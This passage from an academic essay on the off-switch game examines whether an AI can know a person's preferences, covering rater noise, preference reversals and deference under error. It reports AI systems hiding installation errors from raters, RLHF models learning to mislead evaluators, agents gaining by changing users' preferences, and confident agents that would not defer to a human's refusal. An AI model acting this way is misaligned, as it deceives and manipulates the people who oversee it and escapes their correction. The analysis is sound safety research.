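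With this much variation, Robbie can't rely on a standard discount. Suppose Harriet says she would pay $200 for a room. Dividing by 1.21, to correct for the average overstatement of 21 per cent, gives about $165. A room that costs $180 would then be worth booking by her stated figure but not by the corrected one. But the 21 per cent is an average over many people and products, and Harriet could be someone who understates.

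It is also unclear which of the two figures is closer to her preference. Schmidt and Bijmolt treat real payment as the benchmark, which makes sense for a company that wants to set a price. But if an old habit keeps Harriet from paying for hotels she would enjoy, her hypothetical answer may be more accurate. These studies are good evidence that what people say they would pay differs from what they actually pay, but we can't use them to measure how far either figure is from what people want without assuming that one of them is right.

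### Ratings as testimony

AI developers rely on testimony on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses from a system and say which is better. Developers fit a reward model to these judgements, usually with the formula for noisy choice, and train the system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A rater who picks a response is stating that it is better, and her statement can go wrong in the same ways as Harriet's.

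Agreement between raters depends heavily on what they are judging. In *MKA* (2026), raters checked AI systems' work against narrow pass-or-fail criteria, and two raters gave the same verdict 99.8 per cent of the time. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared whole pieces of work from their own occupations. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the professionals agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time.

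High agreement between judges can be partly due to chance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of expert scientists judged whether comments in reviews of research papers were correct, and agreed on 85.8 per cent of them. But two people who each marked 89 per cent of the comments correct at random would agree about 80 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Another measure, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.82, so how reliable the experts appear depends partly on the choice of statistic. When the scientists rated the significance of a comment on a three-point scale, they agreed 59.9 per cent of the time.

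Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, since disagreement can reflect ambiguous material, different interpretations or different values (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026). Robbie wants to know about one person, so how often people agree with themselves matters more. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of cases overall, 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better, and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better.

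If their preferences stayed fixed and each judgement had the same independent chance of error, 68 per cent agreement would mean that one judgement in five was wrong, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. By the same calculation, about 15 per cent of the strong judgements and 29 per cent of the slight ones would be wrong. Noisily rational people would be expected to make more errors when their preferences are slight, though ten people make a small sample. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) offers a different explanation, in which the rater's state shifts between judgements, so the two answers would not be noisy readings of one fixed preference.

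Some ratings may not reflect any opinion. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no view on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also found that when one person rated nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of cases.

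In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, errors like these apparently didn't cancel out across raters, which makes them matter more. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, because a rater who gives nearly every prompt 95 has little room to contradict herself. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding the most inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

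A rater can be perfectly consistent and still mislead the developers. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If the developers meant supportive, a rater who always reads it as informative will pass every consistency test while rating the wrong quality.

Training on ratings can also make the raters' mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on a question-answering task and 18.3 per cent on a programming task. The model earned higher scores by becoming more convincing, without getting better at either task.

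### Raters who see only part of the work

The raters in that experiment were short of time, but even a rater with plenty of time can judge only what she sees, and an agent may do much of its work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what a system did.

In the main example, an agent installs software and a rater then reads the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It then tries to install a second package, which succeeds half the time. The total becomes 11 if the installation succeeds and −4 if it fails. The agent can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure is worth −5.

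When the second installation fails and the agent hides the error, the log shows only that the drivers were installed. Suppose the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after installing the drivers, worth 1, or to have hidden a failure, worth −5. She values the log at the average, −2, and so prefers it to a log that reports a failure.

| Agent's method | Success | Failure | Average |
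|---|---|---|---|
| Report errors, true value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Report errors, value to the rater | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors, true value | 11 | −5 | 3 |
| Hide errors, value to the rater | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user but looks better to the rater, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The rater gives a sincere judgement of what she can see. She isn't lying or deceiving herself, and nothing garbles her answer.

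A more suspicious rater would prevent it. With these numbers, the agent no longer gains by hiding errors once she thinks a silent log means a hidden failure more than five times in six. But suspicion can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. Suppose the second installation succeeds only one time in ten, and she thinks a silent log means a hidden failure nine times in ten. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but she would value the silent log at −4.4. Trying the second installation and reporting the result is worth only −2.5, but she rates it higher, so the agent learns to try it.

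The learning system could try to allow for what the rater can't see. Lang and colleagues show that a system with unlimited ratings, which knows exactly what she sees and what she believes about the rest, can work out the true values in some cases. It can't in the installation example, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The system can learn from her ratings only an average of the two values, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. It could give a very high value to success with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low value to success without suppression, and still fit every rating she would give. In a simulation with the values in the table, a system that allowed for the rater's limited view still learned to hide errors. It found the best policy in the three other cases they tried, though they attributed one of these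 successes to luck.

Random noise in what the rater sees can do less damage than this. Lang and colleagues show that her choices can still identify the values, under suitable assumptions about how she reasons. The problem is more serious when outcomes with different values look the same to her.

### Putting behaviour and testimony together

Behaviour and testimony have different faults, so each can supply what the other lacks, though an agent with both may still not have perfect access to a person's preferences. Harriet's bookings at the hotel that assigns rooms by lot left three possible values for a street room: −10, 10 and 30. If Robbie asks about street rooms and she says she hates them, her answer rules out 10 and 30, provided it is sincere and accurate.

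Agreement between the two sources can also be stronger evidence than either source alone. Suppose her bookings and her answers each match her real preference 90 per cent of the time, and Robbie starts with even odds. If their errors are independent, agreement between them raises the probability to 99 per cent. If the same habit of thrift causes every error in both, agreement raises it only to 90 per cent, the same as one source would.

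Harriet's bookings left the odds that she really prefers modest hotels at 7 to 3. She now says that she does prefer them. If that is true, she would say so 95 per cent of the time. If her thrift is only a habit and she knows it, she might say she prefers them 19 per cent of the time, and her statement would move the odds to 35 to 3. But if she has mistaken the habit for a taste, she would also say she prefers them 95 per cent of the time, and the odds would stay at 7 to 3. Further statements of the same kind would rule out a habit she knows about, but not one she has mistaken for a taste.

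Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers everything Harriet would do, including how she would answer any question, so it still applies if we add her statements to her bookings. Lang and colleagues likewise have to assume a rule linking the rater's values to her ratings before they can prove anything about what the ratings reveal.

With reasonable assumptions, combining the two sources can still work fairly well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model given details of each person's life and tastes correctly predicted 59.6 per cent of their strong preferences between answers. A model fitted to other participants' judgements, using the same kind of personal details, reached 72.8 per cent. The ten participants who returned repeated their own strong preferences 74 per cent of the time, so a much better result may not have been possible with these ratings.

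An agent can get useful results from a person's ratings without an exact model of her. Lang and colleagues prove that where the ratings leave no ambiguity, a small enough error in the agent's model of what the rater believes causes only a small error in the values it infers. But perfect access to Harriet's preferences requires certainty, and Robbie can't be more certain of her answer than it is of its assumptions about how she came to give it.

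## Whether there is a settled preference to learn

In most examples so far, Harriet had a preference about the hotel and Robbie's difficulty was finding it out. But perfect access to her preference also requires that she have a definite one, and U may have no definite sign for her answer to reveal. She may form her view only as she answers. Her view may change because of what Robbie does. Or the hotel may be better for her in one way and worse in another, with no common measure for the two.

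### Preferences formed by the question

The form of a question can affect which option people seem to prefer. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) report three experiments in which they asked a total of 261 male undergraduates about pairs of bets. One bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest win, and the other a smaller chance of a bigger one. The students first chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later named a price for each bet separately. Those who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

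Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who consistently contradicted himself when choosing between two bets and pricing them. Bet A gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise he would lose 150. Bet B gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise he would lose 100. The bets are worth almost the same on average, 385 points for A and 386 for B. He chose B all three times, but he also priced each bet three times and priced A higher each time, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 for B. Random slips are unlikely to explain such a regular pattern. When asked at the start of the interview, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

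Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, so the size of the prize dominates the price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The student would appear to prefer B if Robbie offered him a choice, and A if Robbie asked him to price each bet.

In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the effect again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average. The economists Grether and Plott write in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they then designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics, but the reversals still occurred (Collins and James, 2015). Collins and James credit a later study, *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and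 Cox, 1996), with making reversals less common. That study examined incentives, repetition, feedback and market settings.

Wording can change what people choose even when the form of the question stays the same. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose the first. Another group read that under the first programme 400 people would die, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent chose the first, although the programmes were identical. If the two groups were alike, at least half the people would have chosen differently under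 the other wording.

People may not notice when someone else changes their answer. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) had people choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped some of the choices, and asked for reasons. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for choices they had never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test on people rating AI output. Fifty participants each picked the better response in 20 pairs. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected to 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rival answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised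 it as specific and accurate.

This doesn't prove that the raters had no preference. Someone can prefer one of two unfamiliar texts while both are on the screen and then forget which it was. Some participants also knew more than they said at the time. Nine who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and some justifications drew on the response the person had really chosen. The later effects of swaps are harder to explain by forgetting. Wu cites experiments in which swapped choices between faces carried over into people's next choices, and reversed answers about politics shifted how people intended to vote. If a preference were already settled, a false report of it should not change it.

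Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in existing ratings. They took 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which one person had rated an identical exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that the rater had no opinion in 25 of these cases and formed one on the spot in 14. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such a reply can look balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind. Because the sample contained only inconsistent ratings and the explanations are Ghafouri and colleagues' own judgements, the figures suggest why ratings vary but can't be used to estimate how many raters lack a preference.

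The best reply is that many preferences are steadier than these examples suggest. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when people rated the harmfulness of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 71 per cent of the pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other, though 17 per cent were more than 30 points apart. People also noticed between a third and a half of the swaps involving their moral attitudes, a far higher share than for faces. And Robbie needs to know only the sign of U. If Harriet would value a hotel at anything from 22 to 38, depending on how Robbie describes it, she would approve it under any description, so U is positive even though it has no definite size.

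Another hotel might be worth anything from −5 to 11 to her. Her first answer depends on the description, but she could read both descriptions, see that they are of the same hotel, and settle on a value of 4. If we define U as the value she would reach on reflection, her first answer is an unreliable report of a definite value, and Robbie's access to it is merely imperfect. This works only if she would reach the same verdict wherever her reflection started. If she would settle on 4 after reading one description first and on −2 after reading the other first, there is no fact about whether U is positive or negative for Robbie to learn until somebody decides which kind of reflection counts.

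### Preferences that the agent can change

Harriet may have a firm preference today and a different one next year. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Even if the assistant knew exactly what Alice wanted at each moment, it would still have to decide which request to follow.

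In the assistance game, the parameter θ that fixes the person's reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it change at every step, partly in response to what the agent does. An obvious goal for the agent is then to maximise

R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …,

where R(θₜ) is the reward at step t as the person judges it at that step. This seems respectful, because it always uses the person's current view.

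But it can reward the agent for changing the view. In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, so the first showing is worth −100. After that he likes the material, and each further showing is worth 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If leaving him alone is worth 0, an agent that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. This happens even if the agent gets no reward for spreading conspiracy theories in themselves, because it is rewarded for satisfying Bob's preferences, and those are easier to satisfy once he is converted.

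Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a setting without chance, in which a person has two possible states of mind and only the agent can move them from the first to the second, permanently. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after this change than it could ever be without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. A shorter planning period removes some incentives to influence the person but creates others. A system that plans only one step ahead may offer clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

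Designers could tell the agent to use somebody other than the current Bob as the judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing the judge, and each has a weakness.

| Whose judgement the agent serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The agent gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
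| The person at the start | The agent holds the person to views they have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | The agent can't help them improve on that, and may still push them away from it |
| The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring the future | The agent may still use clickbait, and can't plan |
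| One state of mind that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and the agent may still push the person out of it |
| Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must find the result no worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only thing allowed |

Even an agent that serves the person's original view can end up changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would encourage him to write, and would keep encouraging him after he became a poet, when he would value each further step at −10.

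The off-switch game doesn't include this problem, because U is fixed before the agent moves. Suppose a grand hotel is worth −10 to Harriet, so she would refuse it if Robbie simply asked. If Robbie first spends a week sending her pictures of sea views, she comes to value the stay at 20 and says yes. Judged by her preferences when she answers, the campaign is worth 20 to Robbie and the plain question is worth 0. Robbie defers and reads her answer correctly in both cases. The off switch still works, but it no longer protects the preference she had before the campaign. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF may reward something similar, since a system can win raters over with flattery.

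People do manage to help friends whose wishes change, without a theory of how to do it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make similarly acceptable compromises. They also point out that some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people. The numbers in Bob's example would fit a man who dreads exercise until he gets used to it equally well, and many people would approve of an assistant that got him started. So we can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is legitimate.

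Perfect access to Harriet's preferences can still be meaningful when they change, because we can attach a date to them. There is a definite fact about what Harriet wanted on the morning before Robbie mentioned the hotel, even if it is hard to recover. Without a date, "what Harriet wants" may refer to two opposed preferences. Learning more about her won't tell the designers which date to use, because her view on that may change too.

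### Options that a person cannot rank

Suppose now that nothing changes and Harriet has thought carefully. Robbie proposes a weekend by the sea, which would mean missing a visit to her father. By the standard of her own rest, the booking is worth 5. By the standard of what she owes her father, it is worth −5. If she gives her rest a weight w between 0 and 1, and her duty the remaining 1 − w, then

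U = 5w − 5(1 − w) = 10w − 5.

U is positive if w is above one half and negative if w is below it. If no weight is right for her, U has no sign for a yes or no to reveal. Her preferences are then incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good.

Having incomplete preferences is different from being indifferent. If the booking and the visit were equal for her, any small improvement to one would decide the matter. With a discount worth 1, she would take the booking. If her preferences are incomplete, the same discount raises both of the booking's scores by 1, to 6 and −4, and she may still be unable to decide.

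Whether people's values have gaps like this is disputed. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in holding that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. On this view, the right weights don't exist, so better information couldn't uncover them. A sceptic could answer that Harriet does have a weight and just finds it hard to work out. Her hesitation fits both accounts, so a designer can't safely assume that the weight exists.

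Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, build such gaps into the off-switch game. They give the person two or more utilities where the original game has one. ("Non-Archimedean" refers to a separate proposal in the paper, to rank obedience to a shutdown command above any amount of other value.) They first ask what happens if the agent forces this person to answer yes or no. They assume that she picks a weight each time, and that it varies a little around some average t. If an option is better than the alternative by d₁ on the first standard and d₂ on the second, she chooses it with a probability of about

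Φ( (t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|) ),

where τ is the typical variation in her weight and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z.

Harriet's answers vary only when the two standards conflict. Suppose her weight on rest averages 0.6 and typically varies by 0.1. For the weekend by the sea, d₁ = 5 and d₂ = −5, so the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and she says yes 84 per cent of the time. If the hotel were worth 5 by the first standard and 1 by the second, the fraction would be 8.5 and she would practically always say yes.

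An agent that assumes she has a single utility would infer that the booking is worth 1 to her and that she gives the wrong answer 16 per cent of the time. If Robbie were certain of that figure, it would book without asking, because it would take her refusals for mistakes. But her refusals were correct by the standard of her duty to her father. Benavoli and colleagues also point out that developers usually collect preference data by making raters choose, without letting them say that they can't compare the options.

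They propose letting the person say so. The agent then keeps a separate score for each standard. In one version of the rule, it rejects an action only if another is better by both standards. In a simulation with 100 choices among 60 options, they recovered two hidden utilities well enough to reproduce the choices. They prove that if the person is rational, no other action is better than deferring, and they describe this as essentially the same result as in the original game.

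The result is weaker than that. Suppose Robbie thinks the hotel is equally likely to score 5 for both rest and duty, or 5 for rest and −5 for duty. In the model, things stay as they are unless she finds the booking better, so she approves it only in the first case.

| Robbie's move | Average by the standard of rest | Average by the standard of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 5 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
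| Defer | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Deferring is better than doing nothing. But neither deferring nor booking at once beats the other, because booking is better for Harriet's rest and deferring is better for her duty. In the original game, an uncertain agent facing a rational person had a positive reason to defer. Here it has no reason to rule out either option. Benavoli and colleagues say that an agent in this position remains undecided and takes no action. That would protect Harriet, but the protection would come from a rule about what to do when undecided rather than from the agent's uncertainty.

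Spizzirri makes a related objection to any system that keeps several standards. The system still has to act, and to choose an action it needs a hidden set of weights, an arbitrary way of breaking ties, or a person's ruling on each case. He thinks getting a person's ruling each time is impractical on a large scale. It is practical enough for a weekend away, though, and the best reply from defenders of deference is that Harriet can decide between the options even if she can't compare them.

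Benavoli and colleagues also model a person who has one utility but can't tell two options apart when the difference between them is small. This case looks similar but poses a much smaller problem. If a hotel is worth 2 to Harriet and she can't detect differences below 3, she will hesitate, yet U is still above zero. Robbie's access to U is imperfect, and a closer look at the hotel might improve it. The same is true of a preference that wording distorts but reflection would settle, or one that changes over time but is tied to a known date. Perfect access is ill defined when two standards conflict and no weighting of them is correct, or when reflection could end in opposite verdicts. The formula for the value of deferring averages over values of U, and in these cases there is no such value.

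Harriet may still tell Robbie to book the weekend by the sea. Her answer then settles a question that no earlier fact about her had settled. Robbie may have good reason to respect her answer, but not the reason he has in the off-switch game, where her answer matters only as evidence about U.

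## How errors in the person's answer change the decision to defer

When U has a definite value and Harriet always answers correctly, Robbie can't lose by deferring to her. In Neth's example, Robbie books without asking if barely more than one in a hundred of her answers are misleading. The error rate an agent will tolerate depends mainly on how confident it was before asking.

### How many errors it takes

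Neth changes the hotel example so that Robbie thinks U is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Robbie is now 90 per cent sure that Harriet would like the booking, with an average benefit of 45 if she did, so G = 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The chance that she would dislike it is 10 per cent, with an average harm of 5, so L = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring to an error-free Harriet is worth 40.5, so Robbie still asks but gains only 0.5.

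Now suppose that a fraction e of her answers are misleading, whether because of a bad line, a lie, self-deception or strategy. If she would like the hotel, she says no with probability e and the benefit is lost. If she would dislike it, she says yes with probability e and suffers the harm. Deferring is then worth

(1 − e) × 40.5 − e × 0.5 = 40.5 − 41e.

The expected value of asking falls below 40, the expected value of booking without asking, once Harriet's error rate e is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. Neth concludes that if Harriet's answers are right 98 times in 100, Robbie expects to do better by booking without asking.

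Neth works through this one case, but we can derive a general rule by putting G and L in place of his numbers. Deferring is worth (1 − e)G − eL, which equals G − e(G + L), and acting is worth G − L. Deferring is therefore better than acting when

e < L / (L + G).

(Deferring must also beat switching off, which requires e to be below G / (L + G), but that limit only matters for actions the agent expects to be harmful.) L + G is the average size of U, ignoring its sign, so the rule compares the error rate with the share of that average that comes from harm. In the earlier hotel case, where U ran from −40 to 60, L was 8 and G was 18, so Robbie would defer as long as no more than 8/26 of Harriet's answers, or about 31 per cent, were wrong.

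The highest error rate at which the agent will still defer falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident. It is about 7 per cent if the agent's beliefs form a bell curve centred one standard deviation above zero, 0.4 per cent at two standard deviations, and about one error in 8,000 at three. Neth says he can construct a similar example for any error rate above zero by making Robbie more confident. This is his reply to the objection that people mislead their assistants less than once in a hundred times.

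Real error rates may not be small. When people compared the same pairs of AI answers three days apart, they contradicted themselves often enough to imply that about one judgement in five was wrong, assuming their preferences hadn't changed. If Harriet erred that often, it would still be worth asking her about the first hotel, but not about the second.

### Two kinds of mistake and the cost of asking

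Harriet may be more prone to one kind of mistake than the other. Let a be the rate at which she approves bookings she would dislike, and r the rate at which she rejects bookings she would like. Deferring is worth (1 − r)G − aL, so it beats acting when

rG < (1 − a)L.

Asking Harriet is worthwhile when her correct refusals prevent more harm than her mistaken refusals prevent good. In Neth's hotel example, if she catches every bad booking but blocks two good ones in a hundred, asking her isn't worthwhile. If she catches only one bad booking in a hundred and never blocks a good one, asking her is worthwhile, though the gain is tiny. If she approves everything, asking her is no better or worse than acting without asking. A confident agent therefore has more reason to avoid a strict overseer who is occasionally wrong than a lax one who approves nearly everything.

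This is the main result, in different notation, of Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They show that an agent can make its choice from five numbers: the probability that U is positive, its average when positive, its average when negative, and the probability of a correct answer in each case. (The last term of the printed theorem has the wrong probability, but the proof has the right one.) They model a person who errs as someone who, with some probability, wants the opposite of what is good for her. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive. It is an odd way to model a mistake, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because when the person can only answer yes or no, someone who errs gives the same answer as someone with reversed aims.

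A more serious problem is that the formula works only if Harriet is as likely to reject a very good booking as a slightly good one, though Wängberg and colleagues present it as valid for any pattern of errors. Suppose that good bookings are worth 1 or 19 to her, equally often, and that she always rejects those worth 1 and approves those worth 19. She rejects half of all good bookings, so the formula deducts half of G, but she loses only 1 out of every 20 units of benefit. To value her answers correctly, Robbie needs to know which bookings she gets wrong as well as how many.

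Asking may also have a disadvantage, c, such as an interruption or a delay. With equal error rates, asking is worthwhile when L − e(L + G) is greater than c. If Harriet errs 10 per cent of the time about the first hotel, Robbie will ask as long as c is less than 8 − 2.6 = 5.4. For Neth's hotel, asking is not worthwhile if c is above 0.5, even if she never errs, although there is a one in ten chance that she would dislike the booking.

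The penalty for asking matters less when the possible harm is large. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) imagines a warehouse robot about to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf's bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall. To an operator with certain priorities, the result would be worth −840 on average. The robot doesn't know whether the operator has those priorities, and asking her carries a penalty of 100. If she would treat the question as a warning and stop the robot, asking is worthwhile once the probability that she has those priorities exceeds 100/840, or about 12 per cent. Tong puts the probability at 50 per cent, so asking gains the robot 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average.

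Tong takes the choices in this model from *The Oversight Game*, in which the agent either acts or asks, and the person either trusts the agent or oversees it. The off-switch game is the special case in which she always oversees. If she always trusts, she approves everything, so even a very small penalty for asking makes it worse than acting.

A cost of asking also breaks the tie between asking and acting alone that remained when the agent was certain of U and the person made no errors. If Robbie is sure that the booking is worth 10, asking first reduces that to 10 − c. In the signalling-game model, Benavoli and colleagues find that an agent with no uncertainty never defers when messages are costly, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that a person who values the off switch should not treat her own messages to the agent as a cost. That could be hard in practice, since people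 buy assistants partly to avoid answering questions about everything.

### Hearing an answer without being bound by it

Neth's result may look inconsistent with I. J. Good's theorem of 1967, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Suppose an agent can choose an option f now, or first learn which of several possible answers E is the actual one. Write EU(f) for the expected utility of an option and EU(f | E) for its expected utility after the agent has taken account of E. Good proved that

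Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f),

where p(E) is the probability of each answer, the sum runs over all the answers, and each maximum is over the available options. On the left is the average value of the best choice after each answer. On the right is the value of the best choice now. The inequality holds because the agent could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway, so it can only gain by choosing again after each one.

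The agent gains from hearing the person's answer whenever no single option would be best after every answer. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage gave his own proof in 1954.

The theorem also holds when the answer is unreliable. If the line is bad, Robbie learns only that Harriet seemed to say no, and it can give this as much weight as it deserves. Statisticians call such an answer a garbled signal. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to an agent that can't be sure what it observed, and so changes its probabilities without becoming certain of anything.

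So Robbie still has reason to listen to Harriet, but no reason to bind itself to her answer. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that one assumption behind Good's proof is that the agent has the same options after learning as before. His example of a failure is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is. Deferring breaks the same assumption, because once Robbie has deferred and Harriet has said no, Robbie can no longer book.

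In Neth's hotel example, Robbie can do better by hearing Harriet's answer and then deciding for itself than by deferring to her. If 2 per cent of her answers are misleading, Robbie expects a no with probability 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.116. After a no, the chance that she would dislike the hotel is 0.098/0.116, or about 84 per cent. But the harm if she dislikes it averages only 5, while the benefit if she likes it averages 45, so the booking is still worth about 2.8 on average. Robbie would therefore book whatever she says, which makes hearing her answer worth 40, the same as booking at once. Deferring is worth 39.68, because Robbie would then give up the booking after a no.

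At an error rate of 1 per cent, a refusal would bring the expected value of the booking below zero. Robbie would then agree with the refusal, and deferring and listening would both be worth 40.09. More generally, the formulas above imply that deferring is better than acting exactly when a refusal would persuade the agent that the action is harmful on average.

What Harriet sees depends on how deferring works in practice. If her decision takes effect automatically, as with a physical off switch, Robbie may refuse to let her make it. If Robbie has to carry out her decision, it may ask her and then follow its original plan anyway. Neth finds little reassurance in Robbie's remaining incentive to listen.

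His other objection is that some agents may not value information. Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probabilities because it lacks the evidence for exact ones, and both kinds sometimes avoid free information. As Skyrms points out, the theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A sophisticated agent might well doubt this, because exact updating can require enormous amounts of computation and any physical system can malfunction. Neth has shown elsewhere that even a small doubt can make it rational to refuse information. This objection is weaker against the original off-switch game than it seems, though. If Harriet never errs and her decision takes effect automatically, deferring yields the better of U and 0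 in every case, so even a very cautious agent loses nothing by deferring. The objection matters when her answers can mislead the agent, or when the agent has to interpret them before it acts.

### When people err less as more is at stake

So far, Harriet has been as likely to make a mistake about a disastrous booking as about one that hardly matters. People often take more care when the stakes are higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this in the off-switch paper by assuming a noisily rational person who approves with probability

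π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/T)).

This is the earlier formula for noisy choice with T = 1/β, so a higher T means more errors.

Suppose Robbie thinks that U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. G is then 9 and L is 1, so acting is worth 8, and Robbie should defer if Harriet errs less than 10 per cent of the time. Her error rate is 1 / (1 + e^(10/T)) whether U is 10 or −10. This is below 10 per cent when e^(10/T) is above 9, so T must be below 10 / ln 9, or about 4.55. When T is 4, she errs 7.6 per cent of the time and deferring is worth 8.24, so Robbie defers. When T is 5, she errs 11.9 per cent of the time and deferring is worth 7.81, so Robbie acts without asking.

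If the stakes double to 20 and −20, the limit on T also doubles, to about 9.1. If Harriet's T is 5, she is worth asking about the larger decision but not the smaller one. Greater confidence still lowers the limit, but slowly. With stakes of 10 and −10, the limit is about 2.18 if Robbie is 99 per cent sure and 1.45 if he is 99.9 per cent sure.

The same pattern makes Neth's hotel example less alarming. If Harriet is noisily rational instead of making errors at a constant rate, Robbie keeps asking her until T reaches about 6.6. At that point, nearly 8 per cent of her answers are wrong, compared with 1.2 per cent in Neth's version. Robbie can tolerate more errors because most of them concern bookings that make little difference to her.

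Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper covers an agent whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two moves is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

C stands for a correction, in which the person overrules the agent's best guess. A correction is a no when μ is positive, because the agent would otherwise act, and a yes when μ is negative. The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is the average loss that corrections would cause if they were independent of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the loss from lightning triggering the off switch as often as the person would press it.

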